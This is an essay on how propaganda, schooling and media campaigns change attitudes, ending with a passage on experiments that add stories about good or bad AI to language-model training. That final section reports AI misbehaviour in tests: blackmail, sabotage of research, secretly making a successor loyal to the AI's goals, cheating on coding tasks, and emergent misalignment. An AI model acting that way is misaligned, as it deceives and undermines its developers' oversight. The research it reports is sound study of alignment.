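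The other puzzle is that children born in 1939 had hardly any Nazi schooling, because they were only six when the regime fell. Voigtländer and Voth point to research showing that even preschool children favour their own group and dislike others, and to a former Hitler Youth leader's memory of nationalist teaching at five and six. However, people born in the 1930s also lived through bombing, flight, hunger and occupation as children, which may have made some of them resentful. Comparing people born in 1930 with people born in 1939 would help, because the older ones should be clearly more anti-Semitic if schooling was the main cause.

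### Old prejudices and new lessons

Nazi teaching had more effect where prejudice was already common. Between 1890 and 1912, several parties ran for the German parliament on a mainly anti-Jewish programme, never doing well nationally but winning more than 40% of the vote in some districts. Voigtländer and Voth estimated that people born in the 1930s were about 4 percentage points more likely than other residents to be committed anti-Semites in places where these parties had won no votes, and about 8 points more likely where the parties had averaged a tenth of the vote. Families and neighbours may have confirmed what teachers said in some towns and contradicted it in others. An earlier working paper, Voigtländer and Voth (2012), *(Re-) Shaping Hatred*, also found that a Nazi upbringing had much less effect in areas where left-wing parties had been strong.

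Voigtländer and Voth conclude that schooling probably mattered more than radio or cinema. The number of radio subscribers, cinema seats or Nazi party members per person in a town did not predict how much more anti-Semitic its Nazi-era children became. This is consistent with the evidence that Nazi radio recruited party members and encouraged denunciations, since most of the people who joined the party or denounced others were adults at the time.

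The case for schooling is made only by ruling out other explanations, though, because every German child had Nazi lessons and there is no group without them to compare. The number of radio subscribers is also a rough measure of what children heard, since a child could listen at school or at a neighbour's house. The study gives good evidence that growing up under the Nazis mattered, but only indirect evidence about which part of that upbringing was responsible.

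After the war the Allies ran an opposing campaign. They took over the newspapers, rewrote school curricula, and made people visit concentration camps and watch films about the Holocaust. The working paper reports that anti-Semitism is now lower in the former British and Soviet zones than in the American and French ones, even after allowing for how each area voted before the war. It attributes the difference to resentment where the Allies investigated and punished large parts of the population instead of concentrating on major offenders. That may be right, but with only four zones, almost any regional difference could produce the same pattern. For example, Hamburg was in the British zone and Lower Bavaria in the American zone, but the two regions also differ in many other ways. In the later surveys, 10% of people in Hamburg disagreed that Jews should have equal rights, compared with 48% in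 Lower Bavaria.

### A new politics textbook in China

A recent reform in China provides a much cleaner test of how textbooks affect attitudes. Between 2004 and 2010 the government replaced the politics textbooks in senior high schools, with the stated aim of giving students "a correct worldview". Provinces adopted the new books in different years, and only for students just starting high school. In Hunan, students who started in 2006 used the old books for three years, and those who started in 2007 used the new ones. In Sichuan, both groups used the old books. If the two groups' attitudes differed in Hunan but not in Sichuan, the books are the most likely cause.

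In *Curriculum and ideology* (2017), Cantoni, Chen and colleagues applied this comparison to nearly 2,000 Peking University undergraduates, whom they surveyed online in 2013. The table shows some of the results.

| Outcome | Effect of the new books | Statistically significant? | Persuasion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in local government (1 to 5) | +0.23 | yes | 47% |
| Trust in central government (1 to 5) | +0.13 | yes | 38% |
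| How democratic China is (1 to 10) | +0.25 | yes | 18% |
| Does not always prefer a market economy | +8.7 points | yes | 24% |
| Feels Chinese rather than a world citizen (1 to 5) | +0.05 | no | 8% |
| Would pay to protect the environment | −3.3 points | no | none |
| Has never invested in shares | +5.5 points | yes | 39% |
| Has worked with students from ethnic minorities | +0.2 points | no | 1% |

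The new books changed students' opinions of the government and the economy, but did not clearly change their views on national identity or the environment. Political activity, such as voting, did not clearly change either, though students have few chances to take part in politics. The amount of text the government added on a topic did not predict these results well. The books used the word "democracy" 282 times, up from 11, and students came to see China as more democratic. But mentions of the "Chinese ethnic group" rose from 1 to 100 without a clear effect on identity.

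Across all the outcomes, the median persuasion rate was 8%, and more than a quarter of the rates were above 20%. But a high rate can reflect a change in a small share of students. Cantoni and colleagues counted students as holding the desired view if their answer was at or above the median. For trust in local government the median was 3 out of 5, so a student who moved from 2 to 3 counted as persuaded. Only about a fifth of students were below 3, so a rate of 47% means that the books moved just under a tenth of all students from below 3 to 3 or higher.

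Jun and Lee later recalculated the rates for the six questions about trust in officials, using a method better suited to reforms introduced in stages, and got slightly larger estimates. They also checked whether attitudes had already been changing before the new books arrived, and found a significant difference only for trust in the courts.

Students might only have learned what to say, so Cantoni and colleagues asked for their opinions in ways that did not resemble exam questions. The students answered in private, and their answers were often critical. More of them rated their trust in the police 2 out of 5 than 5 out of 5. The new books also had no effect on trust in banks, charities or foreign investors, so they did not simply make students more agreeable. This evidence makes pretence less likely but cannot rule it out.

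Only 18.6% of Peking University's undergraduates replied, though the rate was similar for students who had used the old and new textbooks. In a later paper survey of 347 students who had not taken part, the effect went in the same direction as in the first survey on 8 of 12 groups of questions. The two surveys gave similar results on trust in officials, but quite different ones on whether ordinary people can choose good leaders. The university's students are also among the best in the country at absorbing textbooks and have a reputation for liberal views, so students elsewhere might have responded more or less strongly.

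### What communism left behind

East Germans lived under communism from 1945 to 1990, a far longer exposure than three years of politics lessons. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2005), in *Good bye Lenin (or not?)*, found that after reunification East Germans were more in favour of redistribution and state intervention than West Germans. The difference was especially large among older people, who had lived under communism longest.

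Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln expected the views of East and West Germans to converge within one or two generations, which now looks too optimistic. Between 1997 and 2002 the gap narrowed on all five survey questions about whether the state should provide financial security, but by 2017 it had clearly narrowed further only on the question about support for the unemployed. Even among people born after reunification, those whose parents came from the East were more likely to favour state provision, so families seem to have passed the attitude on.

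It is much less clear that communist teaching was the cause. NBER's *The Effects of Communism on Popular Preferences* (2006), a summary of the research, attributes about a third of the difference to the East being poorer and so gaining more from redistribution. The rest could come from indoctrination or from being used to a state that provided jobs, childcare and pensions. East Germans were also more likely to think that social conditions, rather than effort, determine how people's lives turn out. This is a basic communist doctrine, but someone whose factory closed in 1991 could have reached the same conclusion from that experience. Many people also left for the West before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961. They probably liked the system less than those who stayed, so their departure may explain part of the gap.

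*Echoes of the Past* (Nikolova and Popova, 2023) describes attitudes to freedom of speech as another lasting legacy of communism. The effects of teaching and experience are even harder to separate here, because people who heard official arguments against free speech could also see what happened to those who spoke freely.

The Soviet campaign against religion had mixed results, despite extreme force. From the 1920s the government closed most churches, imprisoned or killed many priests, and promoted atheism through schools, lectures, museums and the League of the Militant Godless, which claimed millions of members. Yet in the January 1937 census, which the government later suppressed, more than half of the people over 15 who answered a question about religion said they were believers. Admitting belief to a state official was risky, so the true share was probably higher.

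Churchgoing fell much further than belief, as one would expect when a government closes churches. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the share of Russians who called themselves Orthodox more than doubled in under twenty years, but few of them went to church even once a month. Many may have called themselves Orthodox more because they were Russian than because they believed in God. In that case, the campaign did lasting damage to religious practice but didn't turn most people into convinced atheists.

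Results elsewhere in the communist bloc varied widely. In 2008 about half of East Germans said they did not believe in God, while most Poles had remained Catholic. Many East Germans came from a Protestant tradition in which churchgoing was already declining, whereas in Poland the Catholic Church was closely tied to national identity and became a refuge for the opposition. As with Nazi teaching, the campaign against religion seems to have worked best where people were already moving in its direction, though two countries are too few to prove it.

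### How much was teaching, and how much was force?

The Nazi and Soviet governments did far more than teach. Nazi Germany made anti-Semitism the law, and children watched the state rob and deport their Jewish neighbours while most adults did nothing. Soviet citizens heard arguments against their churches and also lost them. Censorship kept people from hearing replies, and ordinary life changed along with the lessons. Cantoni and colleagues make a similar point about Nazi schooling, which arrived with many other changes that could have shaped beliefs. So neither the German nor the Soviet evidence can show what books, films and lessons would have done alone.

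Fear is still a poor explanation for the survey answers, because the Nazi state had been gone for half a century and anti-Semitism had become a public taboo. If anything, respondents had reason to hide anti-Semitic views. Force helps to explain how the Nazis reached every child, and it may have made their message more convincing, but some of those children still believed it long after the coercion ended.

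The Chinese reform helps answer another part of the objection. Students who used the old textbooks and those who used the new ones lived under the same party, censorship and exam pressure, so the difference between them probably comes from what the books said. But both groups had to study their books for a university entrance exam, in a country that restricts rival views. The same chapters might have much less effect in a country where students could ignore them or easily read opposing views.

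Large and lasting effects seem to require near-total exposure, with compulsory lessons, youth groups and the press all repeating the same message for years. A magazine or a foreign radio station has far less control over what people hear. Even with such control, the Nazis were much less successful where local opinion had been against them, and Soviet atheism did not last among most Russians.

The case for early exposure is weaker. The Chinese students were in their mid-teens when they started using the new books, and among East Germans the effect was strongest in those who had spent the most years under communism, many of them as adults. Childhood may still be when people are easiest to influence, but testing that would require comparing children and adults who had received the same message for the same length of time, and none of these studies does so.

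## What randomised trials and formal evaluations of media campaigns found

A randomised trial can isolate the effect of a single programme because researchers choose at random who sees or hears it. Nazi and Soviet children were exposed to lessons, laws and fear at the same time, so nobody can tell how much the lessons alone changed their beliefs. Trials also don't have to assume, as signal-strength studies do, that the hills blocking a broadcast are unrelated to local politics.

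Randomised trials are weak evidence about how long campaigns affect whole societies. Researchers can assign villages or a few thousand people, but not countries, and nobody has run a propaganda trial that lasted thirty years. Researchers also usually pay or invite people to watch, while a real campaign has to compete with rival messages for its audience.

One of the largest trials, which came fairly close to a real campaign, covered about 5 million people in Burkina Faso. Rachel Glennerster, Joanna Murray and Victor Pouliquen randomly chose which local radio areas would get a family-planning campaign. After two and a half years, women in the campaign areas were 5.9 percentage points more likely to use modern contraception. This is good evidence that radio can change a specific behaviour across a large area, but changing what a society values is a much broader aim.

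### A reconciliation serial in Rwanda

In 1994 extremists in Rwanda, encouraged by a popular radio station, killed about three quarters of the country's Tutsi minority. Ten years later a charity called LaBenevolencija launched *Musekeweya* ("New Dawn"), a radio soap opera about two neighbouring communities that slide into violence. A young couple from opposite sides defy their leaders and start a movement for peace. The writers never mentioned Hutus or Tutsis, because the censors would have objected.

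Paluck (2009), in *Reducing Intergroup Prejudice and Conflict Using the Media*, tested the serial *Musekeweya* on 480 adults in 12 communities. Paluck matched the communities in pairs and randomly chose one in each pair to hear the serial, while the other heard a soap opera about health. Once a month for a year, research assistants played four 20-minute episodes to each group, and nearly everyone attended. At the end of the year, interviewers asked participants how far they agreed with a series of statements.

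| Statement (shortened) | Paluck's category | Effect of the reconciliation serial |
|---|---|---|
| Mass violence grows out of small acts | belief | none |
| Bystanders to evil are also responsible | belief | none |
| Marriage between groups helps peace | belief | none |
| People can recover from trauma | belief | less agreement |
| I tell my children to marry within our group | norm | less agreement |
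| It is naive to trust | norm | less agreement |
| We should keep quiet when we disagree | norm | less agreement |
| There is mistrust in my community | norm | none |

The serial had moderate effects on norms. Someone with a 50% chance of telling their children to marry within the group would have had about a 40% chance after a year of listening. The serial either did not change beliefs or moved them slightly in the wrong direction. One of its main lessons was that ordinary people become violent through ordinary psychology, but in group discussions its listeners blamed "evil people" more often than listeners to the health programme did (17.4% of comments against 4.9%).

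Paluck also observed how people behaved at a farewell party, where an assistant gave each community a stereo and a set of tapes and suggested that people decide how to share them. In the health communities, someone would usually propose handing everything to the local authority and the rest would agree. Researchers recorded one dissenting view across the six health communities and seven across the six reconciliation communities. The counts were the same for comments about the group's ability to cooperate.

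The method is ingenious because people thought the research was over, but it produced only six pairs of conversations. Paluck reports both differences as statistically significant, yet two of the six pairs tied on each measure, and the other four would all lean the same way by chance alone one time in eight.

The famous conclusion that the serial changed norms but not beliefs also depends on how Paluck classified the statements as norms or beliefs. "We should keep quiet when we disagree" could easily be a personal belief about how to behave. The statement about mistrust in the community is the closest to a perceived norm in the strict sense, and answers to it did not change. It may be safer to conclude that the serial changed what listeners thought people should do, but not how they explained violence and trauma.

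### HIV in Nigeria, domestic violence in Uganda

*MTV Shuga* is a television drama about young Africans, sex and HIV. Abhijit Banerjee, Eliana La Ferrara and Victor Orozco-Olvera (2019) tested a Nigerian season of it on about 5,000 people aged 18 to 25 in towns and cities of south-western Nigeria. They randomly assigned 80 screening sites to show either *Shuga* or a drama without the HIV messages, and measured the results about eight months later.

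*Shuga* viewers knew more about HIV, had more favourable attitudes to people living with it, and were about twice as likely to get an HIV test. Testing was rare in both groups, so this meant only a few extra people tested in every hundred. The trial did not measure new HIV infections, but it did test for chlamydia, another sexually transmitted infection, which was less than half as common among women in the *Shuga* group as among women in the comparison group. The chlamydia result matters most because viewers can't change a laboratory result by saying what they think the researcher wants to hear. However, men showed no such difference, and a trial that measures many outcomes will sometimes find a large effect in one subgroup by chance.

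Some of the *Shuga* audiences also saw material about what other young people thought, and some viewers could bring friends. Neither addition made a significant difference, though both should have made the drama more effective if it worked by changing perceived norms. Banerjee and colleagues concluded that *Shuga* worked mainly by informing people, nearly the opposite of Paluck's conclusion.

The results of a trial in Uganda were more like those from Rwanda. Donald Green, Anna Wilke and Jasper Cooper (2020) showed short films about violence against women to over 10,000 people in 112 villages. Several months later, people in villages where the films were shown were just as likely as others to say that a husband may sometimes beat his wife. But they were much more willing to report an attack to the authorities, and fewer women there had experienced violence.

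The trials may disagree because the campaigns dealt with different subjects. A young Nigerian who doesn't know where to get tested or how treatment works can learn this from a drama in an hour. But Rwandans already had their own memories of how the killing began, and when the serial taught that violence builds gradually, some objected that in 1994 it had come "like a sudden rain".

### Two national campaigns with opposite reputations

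From 1998 the US government ran the National Youth Anti-Drug Media Campaign, which used television, radio, print and the internet to discourage teenagers from taking drugs, especially marijuana. By 2004 it had cost about $1 billion. Most young people recalled seeing anti-drug advertisements every week.

Because the campaign covered the whole country, its evaluators had no region without it to use as a comparison. Robert Hornik and colleagues (2008) instead interviewed a national sample of young people up to four times between 1999 and 2004, starting with 8,117 and ending with 5,126. They compared those who recalled many advertisements with similar young people who recalled few, to see which group was more likely to start using marijuana later.

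Most of the evaluators' analyses found no effect, and the effects they did find were the opposite of what the campaign intended. At one stage, teenagers who had seen more advertisements later had weaker intentions to avoid marijuana and weaker anti-drug norms, and at another they were somewhat more likely to have started using it. Selection could explain this, since teenagers who are already curious about drugs may notice drug advertisements more. The evaluators adjusted for many differences between teenagers and measured exposure before outcomes, which makes selection less likely but doesn't rule it out. The evaluation therefore provides good evidence that the campaign didn't help, and reasonable grounds to suspect, but not conclude, that it did harm.

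The evaluators' explanation for the possible harm was that a teenager who sees warnings about marijuana every week may reasonably infer that many other teenagers smoke it, which makes smoking it seem normal.

The Harvard Alcohol Project has a much better reputation. In 1988 Jay Winsten of the Harvard School of Public Health began asking Hollywood writers and producers to mention the designated driver, the member of a group who stays sober to drive the others home. Over the next four television seasons the idea appeared in more than 160 prime-time episodes, including *Cheers* and *L.A. Law*, usually as a line or two of dialogue. Dictionaries soon added the term. The project's supporters point out that there were 23,626 alcohol-related traffic deaths in 1988 and about 30% fewer in 1994.

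The scripts almost certainly helped make the phrase familiar, but it is much less clear that they saved lives. Deaths involving alcohol were already falling before 1988. During the 1980s, the states that still allowed drinking below the age of 21 raised their limit to 21, police set up more checkpoints, states took licences away faster, and Mothers Against Drunk Driving campaigned for all these changes. Nobody withheld the episodes from some cities as a comparison, so it is hard to separate their effect from the effects of these other changes.

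Supporters of the anti-drug campaign made the same kind of argument when marijuana use among American teenagers fell in the early 2000s. The White House drug office cited the fall as evidence that its advertisements worked. Without a formal evaluation, the campaign might now be remembered as a success. An evaluation of the Harvard project could have found that it worked or that it didn't.

The Harvard project may still have had the better design. It promoted a small, easy act to people who mostly already disapproved of drunk driving, and it showed likeable characters doing it as if everybody did. The anti-drug advertisements urged teenagers to resist drugs but kept reminding them that drugs were tempting.

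### Videos from Beijing and Washington

Governments now reach foreign audiences mostly through video, which makes trials cheap to run. Mattingly, Incerti and colleagues ran one in 19 countries (*Chinese State Media Persuades a Global Audience*, 2025). It had 6,276 respondents, according to Domino Theory, a news site based in Taiwan. One group watched four videos from China's state media, another watched four from American stations such as Voice of America, a third watched two of each, and a comparison group watched nature videos. Everyone answered the same questions before and after watching.

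The Chinese videos, which emphasised growth, stability and competent leadership, moved the average respondent from slightly preferring the American model to slightly preferring the Chinese one. This is a large shift for a few minutes of viewing. American videos were less persuasive in direct competition.

Comparing the raw shifts exaggerates the difference in persuasiveness between the Chinese and American videos, because the Chinese videos had far more people to win over. According to CSIS, a Washington research institute, only 16% of the comparison group preferred China's political system to the American one. The American videos raised the preference for the US system by 8 points. If everyone else already preferred that system, 8 points would be half the largest possible increase.

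There are better reasons to doubt that the shift would last. Respondents answered right after watching the videos, usually without seeing a reply to them. Many had probably never compared the two systems before, and an opinion formed in ten minutes can disappear as easily. Some may also have guessed what the researchers expected. Respondents had also agreed to watch, and a later study that Incerti and Mattingly cite found that the people most persuaded by CGTN, China's international news channel, were the least likely to choose to watch it.

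Two of the same researchers have since found that Chinese state videos can backfire. In *Foreign influencer operations*, Incerti, Elkobi and Mattingly (2026) built a copy of TikTok and had over 8,500 Americans use it for four minutes. Some feeds included state media, and others included videos by influencers who praise China but are not openly tied to its government. The influencers made viewers more favourable to China. State media made them less favourable, mainly through videos that criticised the United States or showed off Chinese power. Each extra minute of influencer videos raised favourability by about 0.1 points on a four-point scale, and each extra minute of state media lowered it by about 0.05.

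This backlash makes it less likely that respondents in such trials just say what they think the researchers want to hear. It also shows how much the result depends on the audience and the clips. Neither kind of video affected whether people clicked to sign a petition condemning the Chinese government over the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989.

Kao (2026), in *How the Pro-Beijing Media Influences Voters*, tested something closer to ordinary news reading. In the two weeks before Taiwan's January 2020 election, Kao offered randomly chosen voters a website with political news from the *China Times*, a Taiwanese newspaper whose owner has large business interests in China, and a small bonus for reading it for three minutes a day. Others got the paper's entertainment news or nothing. Software tracked what they read. Only about half of those offered a website opened it, and 44% of those who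 did met the three-minute target.

Kao estimates that sustained reading moved 15.9% of the people who had not planned to vote for Han Kuo-yu, the candidate Beijing preferred. The effect came almost entirely from voters without a party and voters already friendly to China, many of whom were unsure about an unusual candidate. People who were sceptical of China did not move towards Han, and their opinion of China, if anything, worsened. The final survey went out the day after the election, so the trial cannot show whether the effect outlived the campaign. Fewer than half of the original 2,077 participants completed that survey.

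### How fast persuasion fades, and whether it adds up

For *Dynamic Persuasion* (2025), Baum, Berinsky and colleagues showed Americans news items in July 2021 about breaking up large technology companies, then went back to the same people a week later. Items in the style of MSNBC, a liberal channel, supported breaking up the companies, and items in the style of Fox News opposed it. A comparison group got items about food. The table shows the effect on the number of companies, out of nine, that people wanted to break up.

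| What people saw | Effect at once | Effect a week later |
|---|---|---|
| MSNBC articles | +0.17 | +0.24 |
| Fox articles | −0.21 | about 0 |
| MSNBC video | +0.49 | +0.23 |
| Fox video | −0.31 | −0.11 (may be zero) |

The video effects shrank by half or more in a week, while one of the article effects vanished and the other apparently grew, though that growth is probably noise. Only 38% of the people in the article experiment and 54% of those in the video experiment came back for the follow-up. In an earlier experiment on marijuana, a single Fox article still had a detectable effect two weeks later. These results suggest that some persuasion lasts a week or two, and that nobody can yet predict how much. The experiments also used topics on which both parties were divided, where opinions are easier to change.

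A week may seem too short to tell anyone much about a campaign that lasts for years. But the rate of fading determines what repetition can achieve. In a simple model, a person sees one message a week, and opinion eventually settles at

total effect = e/(1 − r)

where

- e is the effect of one message;
- r is the share of that effect which survives until the next message.

Suppose a message is repeated weekly and moves opinion by 1 point each time. If half of the effect remains after each week, as with the MSNBC video, years of repetition move opinion by only 2 points in total. If 90% remains, the total is 10 points. A trial that measures opinion once, straight after the first message, would get the same result in both cases.

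In the model, the tenth message is as persuasive as the first, which is doubtful. Baum and colleagues review one earlier experiment in which a second dose of partisan news had less effect than the first, and another in which it had no further effect. Listeners may get bored, or the message may already have reached everyone who was open to it.

Baum and colleagues tried to measure this directly by giving some people marijuana articles from the same channel two weeks running. Each of the nine possible combinations of articles went to at most 148 people, and the results were too imprecise to be of much use. The effect of two Fox articles could have been anything from nearly six times the effect of one to almost five times as large in the opposite direction.

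They then calculated how many people a proper test would need just to distinguish the effect of two articles from that of one. Even if a second article added as much as the first, the full design would need 33,083 people, and a simpler version that tested only Fox would need 11,028. If the second article added half as much, the test would need roughly four times as many people, because the required sample grows with the inverse square of the effect.

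Trials are worst at testing the claim that matters most for a large campaign, that small effects build up over years. There is no experimental support for treating the small effects in short trials as proof that propaganda is harmless, as some people do, or for multiplying them by the number of broadcasts to estimate a campaign's total effect, as others do. The trials in Rwanda and Burkina Faso exposed people repeatedly for a year or more, but they compared a whole series with none, so they can't show whether the later episodes added anything to the effect of the earlier ones.

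### Why perceived norms may be easier to change

People know much less about their neighbours' opinions than about their own. Their guesses about what others think may rest on a few remarks, so a small amount of new evidence can change them. Their own beliefs are harder for a campaign to change because they often rest on experience, family and religion.

The clearest demonstration came from an experiment that used a statistic rather than a drama. Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) asked about 500 young married men in Riyadh whether women should be allowed to work outside the home. In private 87% said yes, but most of the men underestimated how many others agreed. The researchers told a random half the true figure. In that group 32% signed their wives up for a job-matching service, compared with 23% of the others, and several months later their wives were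 more likely to have applied for a job outside the home. Since most of the men already supported women working, the information changed their behaviour by showing them that other men would not disapprove.

Broadcasts can do something similar if people hear them together, because each listener also learns that the neighbours heard the message and how they reacted. Eric Arias (2019) tested this in a town in southern Mexico with a radio drama about violence against women. People who heard it in public, over the town's loudspeakers or at a meeting, became less accepting of violence and thought their neighbours had too. Those who got it on a CD to play at home hardly changed. Everyone in Paluck's Rwandan study also listened in groups, so listening together may have contributed as much to the result as the script did.

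Group listening can also do harm. In a later trial in eastern Congo, Paluck (2010) added a talk show that encouraged listeners to discuss a similar drama. They discussed it more, but they also became less tolerant and less willing to help people they disliked, perhaps because they discovered shared grievances by talking.

A recent experiment in China suggests that much of a video's effect can depend on viewers' guesses about what other people think. In *Political Persuasion in the Information Age*, a 2026 conference paper, nationalist videos supporting a law reduced the share of viewers willing to send the government critical feedback by 4.8 percentage points, from about 11%. Videos critical of the law raised it by 6.6 points. In a follow-up, the researchers told people how many others thought badly of the law's critics, and the videos then had no effect. The most likely explanation is that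 viewers had been using the videos to judge how risky or unpopular criticism would be. The new information may instead have put nearly everyone off criticising, leaving little for the videos to change.

Norms are not always the easier target. *MTV Shuga* worked mostly by giving young people facts, and extra information about their peers had no added effect. A norm campaign helps most where many people privately agree with its aim but wrongly think they are alone, as in Riyadh. Where people disagree with the aim, a campaign can only create a false impression of agreement, which will last until they learn what others think.

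## What happens when stories about good or bad AI are added to training

Researchers can test the effect of stories on language models with a controlled experiment that would be impossible with whole countries. They train several models on the same text, add stories about well-behaved machines to one model's training and stories about dangerous machines to another's, and compare the results. Because the researchers choose what each model is trained on, the results aren't biased by self-selection, as they can be when people choose their own newspapers and radio programs.

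In every experiment below, the researchers chose the documents, when the model saw them, and what training followed. Someone who posts a story online controls none of this. The experiments can therefore show how such text affects a model once it is in the training data, but not whether an outside author could get it there.

### Why a model might act like the machines in stories

The hypothesis of self-fulfilling misalignment is that models misbehave partly because they have learned from human writing that AI systems misbehave. Pretraining text includes novels about murderous computers and research papers about deceptive AI. When a developer later has the model act as an "AI assistant" in a conversation, the model predicts what such a character would do next, and it may draw on those descriptions. If so, writing about dangerous AI could make it slightly more likely, and writing about good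 AI could make models safer.

Anthropic found a hint of this in a test that gave Claude Sonnet 4 a chance to sabotage cancer research. The model misbehaved much more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Safety training had taught it how Claude behaves, so under another name it presumably relied more on what it had read about AI in general. Anthropic thinks science fiction was probably the source of the misbehavior, but the test does not show this.

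### Four models raised on different text

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran the first controlled test of the hypothesis. They used models with 6.9 billion parameters, or adjustable numbers. Each model learned from 500 billion tokens of web text and then 50 billion tokens of midtraining data, at a cost of about $35,000. The four main versions were

- a baseline, trained on ordinary text, including whatever it said about AI;
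- a filtered version, for which a keyword list removed about 9% of the text, to get rid of nearly everything about AI and about other intelligent non-humans behaving badly;
- a negative version, trained on ordinary text plus about 1% of synthetic documents in which an AI chooses to misbehave;
- a positive version, trained on ordinary text plus about 1% of synthetic documents in which an AI faces similar situations and behaves well.

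The test had 4,174 questions, each with a situation and two possible actions. In one, an AI is designing its successor and can give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals. The synthetic documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions, with about 2,800 documents of each kind per question. These documents were written as research papers, news articles, science fiction and film plots. The other 1,503 questions came from textbook material and had no matching documents. The table shows how often each version chose the misaligned action.

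| Version | Matching documents: before post-training, after | No matching documents: before post-training, after |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 45%, 41% | 40%, 39% |
| Filtered | 31%, 31% | 22%, 26% |
| Negative | 51%, 27% | 40%, 19% |
| Positive | 9%, 12% | 6%, 10% |

The figures after post-training are for models told that they are AI assistants. The rates differed somewhat with other instructions. For example, when told to be helpful, honest and harmless, the baseline chose the misaligned action 34% of the time and the positive version 9%.

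The positive documents had a very large effect, which carried over to questions without matching documents. However, those questions had the same format and covered the same kinds of risk as the questions with matching documents, so the effect did not have to generalize far. On a standard personality test, which was less similar to the documents, the versions of the model differed little in traits such as agreeableness.

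The filtered version did better than the baseline, which suggests that existing writing about AI does some harm. But the filter also removed a lot of technical writing about machine learning, so the difference can't be attributed to stories about evil robots.

The evidence that the negative documents did harm is weaker than it looks. Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would give a misalignment rate of 50%, and the negative version's 51% could come from a model with hardly any preference. The baseline's 45% is also close to guessing. The baseline was the version most inclined to pick an answer because of its position, and since Tice and colleagues asked every question in both orders, this habit pushes its score towards 50%. The positive version's 9% is too low to be explained by guessing.

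### What survived later training

All four versions then went through the same post-training, first on about two million sample conversations and then on comparisons of better and worse answers. The positive version lost a little of its advantage but stayed far ahead. Surprisingly, the negative version ended up better behaved than the baseline. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model which has seen a lot of bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it.

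However, the result depended on when the negative documents were added. In further runs, they appeared only during midtraining, or only in a short extra stage after it. Those models chose the misaligned action 67% and 74% of the time before post-training, well above chance, and about 47% of the time afterwards, compared with 41% for the baseline. So negative documents added late in training can probably make the finished model worse. Nobody has a good explanation for why including them throughout training had the opposite effect.

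To see whether the differences would wear off, Tice and colleagues trained the finished models on another 730 million tokens of harmless multiple-choice questions and Python code. The misalignment rates stayed roughly the same as after post-training.

The positive documents gave the model a better starting point but did not protect it against later harmful training. The researchers trained copies of each version on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or encouragement to take up dangerous sports. All of the copies began to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, an effect known as emergent misalignment. When asked what it would do as ruler of the world, a copy of the positive version trained on risky financial advice recommended "absolute censorship".

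The models were small, and each version was trained only once, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. Adding the positive documents also lowered scores on tests of general ability by an average of 2 to 4 percentage points.

### OpenAI's test on a stronger model

In March 2026, Korbak and eight colleagues published OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, which used some of the same documents to train a more capable model, similar in size to the company's o4-mini. Between pretraining and post-training, one copy was trained on 230,000 positive documents, about 340 million tokens. Another was trained on the same number of negative documents, and a third on neither. All three were then trained to reason through problems in mathematics, coding and other subjects, partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes whatever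 earns a reward more likely.

On the two-choice questions from the earlier study, the positive model behaved best of the three and the negative one worst, as expected. The gaps were smaller, and all three models behaved much better than the 6.9-billion-parameter ones had.

The pattern disappeared in more realistic tests. Seven tests used conversations or written scenarios, including real ChatGPT conversations chosen because they tended to draw out deception. The positive and negative models did about equally well on five. On the other two, the positive model was better at resisting blackmail, and the negative model was better on a test of concern for people's long-term wellbeing. Both did at least as well as the model that had read neither kind of document. The three models also did not differ significantly on average when they worked as agents with chances to break rules secretly or cheat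 on impossible coding problems.

One possible explanation is that training on any text about AI misbehaviour makes the subject more prominent to the model, which then learns good conduct more easily in later training. That would also fit the negative version's odd improvement in the earlier study. But OpenAI offers this only as a guess, and it does not explain why the late negative documents did lasting harm to the smaller models.

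An important limit of the test was that the later training included no safety training. The researchers left it out to see the effect of the documents alone, but developers normally include it, and the documents might have helped the model learn from it. They also tried only one kind of document at one stage, and did not check whether the documents had made the models better at noticing that they were being tested.

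If models learn from text about AI and write more and more of it, bad behaviour could in principle grow from one generation to the next. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*. They gave a model a trait, such as misalignment, had it write documents, trained a fresh copy of the original model on them, and repeated the cycle. The trait grew stronger in only 12 of 270 runs, and in those runs the writing usually became less coherent. In the rest, the trait faded or stayed level. The experiments were tiny compared with pretraining, but they give no reason to expect a runaway effect from documents alone.

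### Anthropic's constitution and short stories

Anthropic trained a model on a large set of documents, mostly about Claude's constitution, mixed with fictional stories about AI systems that behave admirably. The constitution sets out the character and values the company wants Claude to have. After this training, the rate of blackmail, which had worried Anthropic in earlier models, fell from 65% to 19% in a test.

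That figure is for the whole mixture, so it does not show how much the fiction contributed. In one comparison, a base model trained on 14 million tokens of stories, and no constitution documents, misbehaved significantly less than one not trained on the stories. In another, adding about 12,000 stories to the constitution documents reduced the rate of blackmail and similar misconduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3, compared with the documents alone. The stories were not about blackmail, and many showed an AI handling a difficult conversation calmly.

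Anthropic thinks the stories worked because they described the AI's reasons as well as its actions. Its experiments with sample conversations support this. Training a model on about 10,000 examples of an AI refusing to misbehave in situations very similar to the test reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also discussed its values, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set, in which the AI advised a person facing an ethical dilemma, worked as well as the best of the large sets.

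Models trained on the constitution documents behaved better than the others at the start of reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness, and they kept that lead throughout. This is the clearest sign so far that added documents can improve behavior in something like a commercial training process, although the company was evaluating its own method and has not tested every kind of misconduct. It also does not know whether the stories' emphasis on psychological health was necessary or whether any stories about a kind AI would have worked.

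### Does early reading matter more?

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, tested whether it is better to introduce good values at the start of a model's training or near the end. They inserted short comments into about 10% of the existing documents instead of adding whole new ones. In each comment, an assistant reflects in the first person on what it has just read, following a written constitution. The comments averaged 53 tokens and made up about 0.5% of the text. One model was trained on them throughout pretraining, another only in the final stage, and others not at all.

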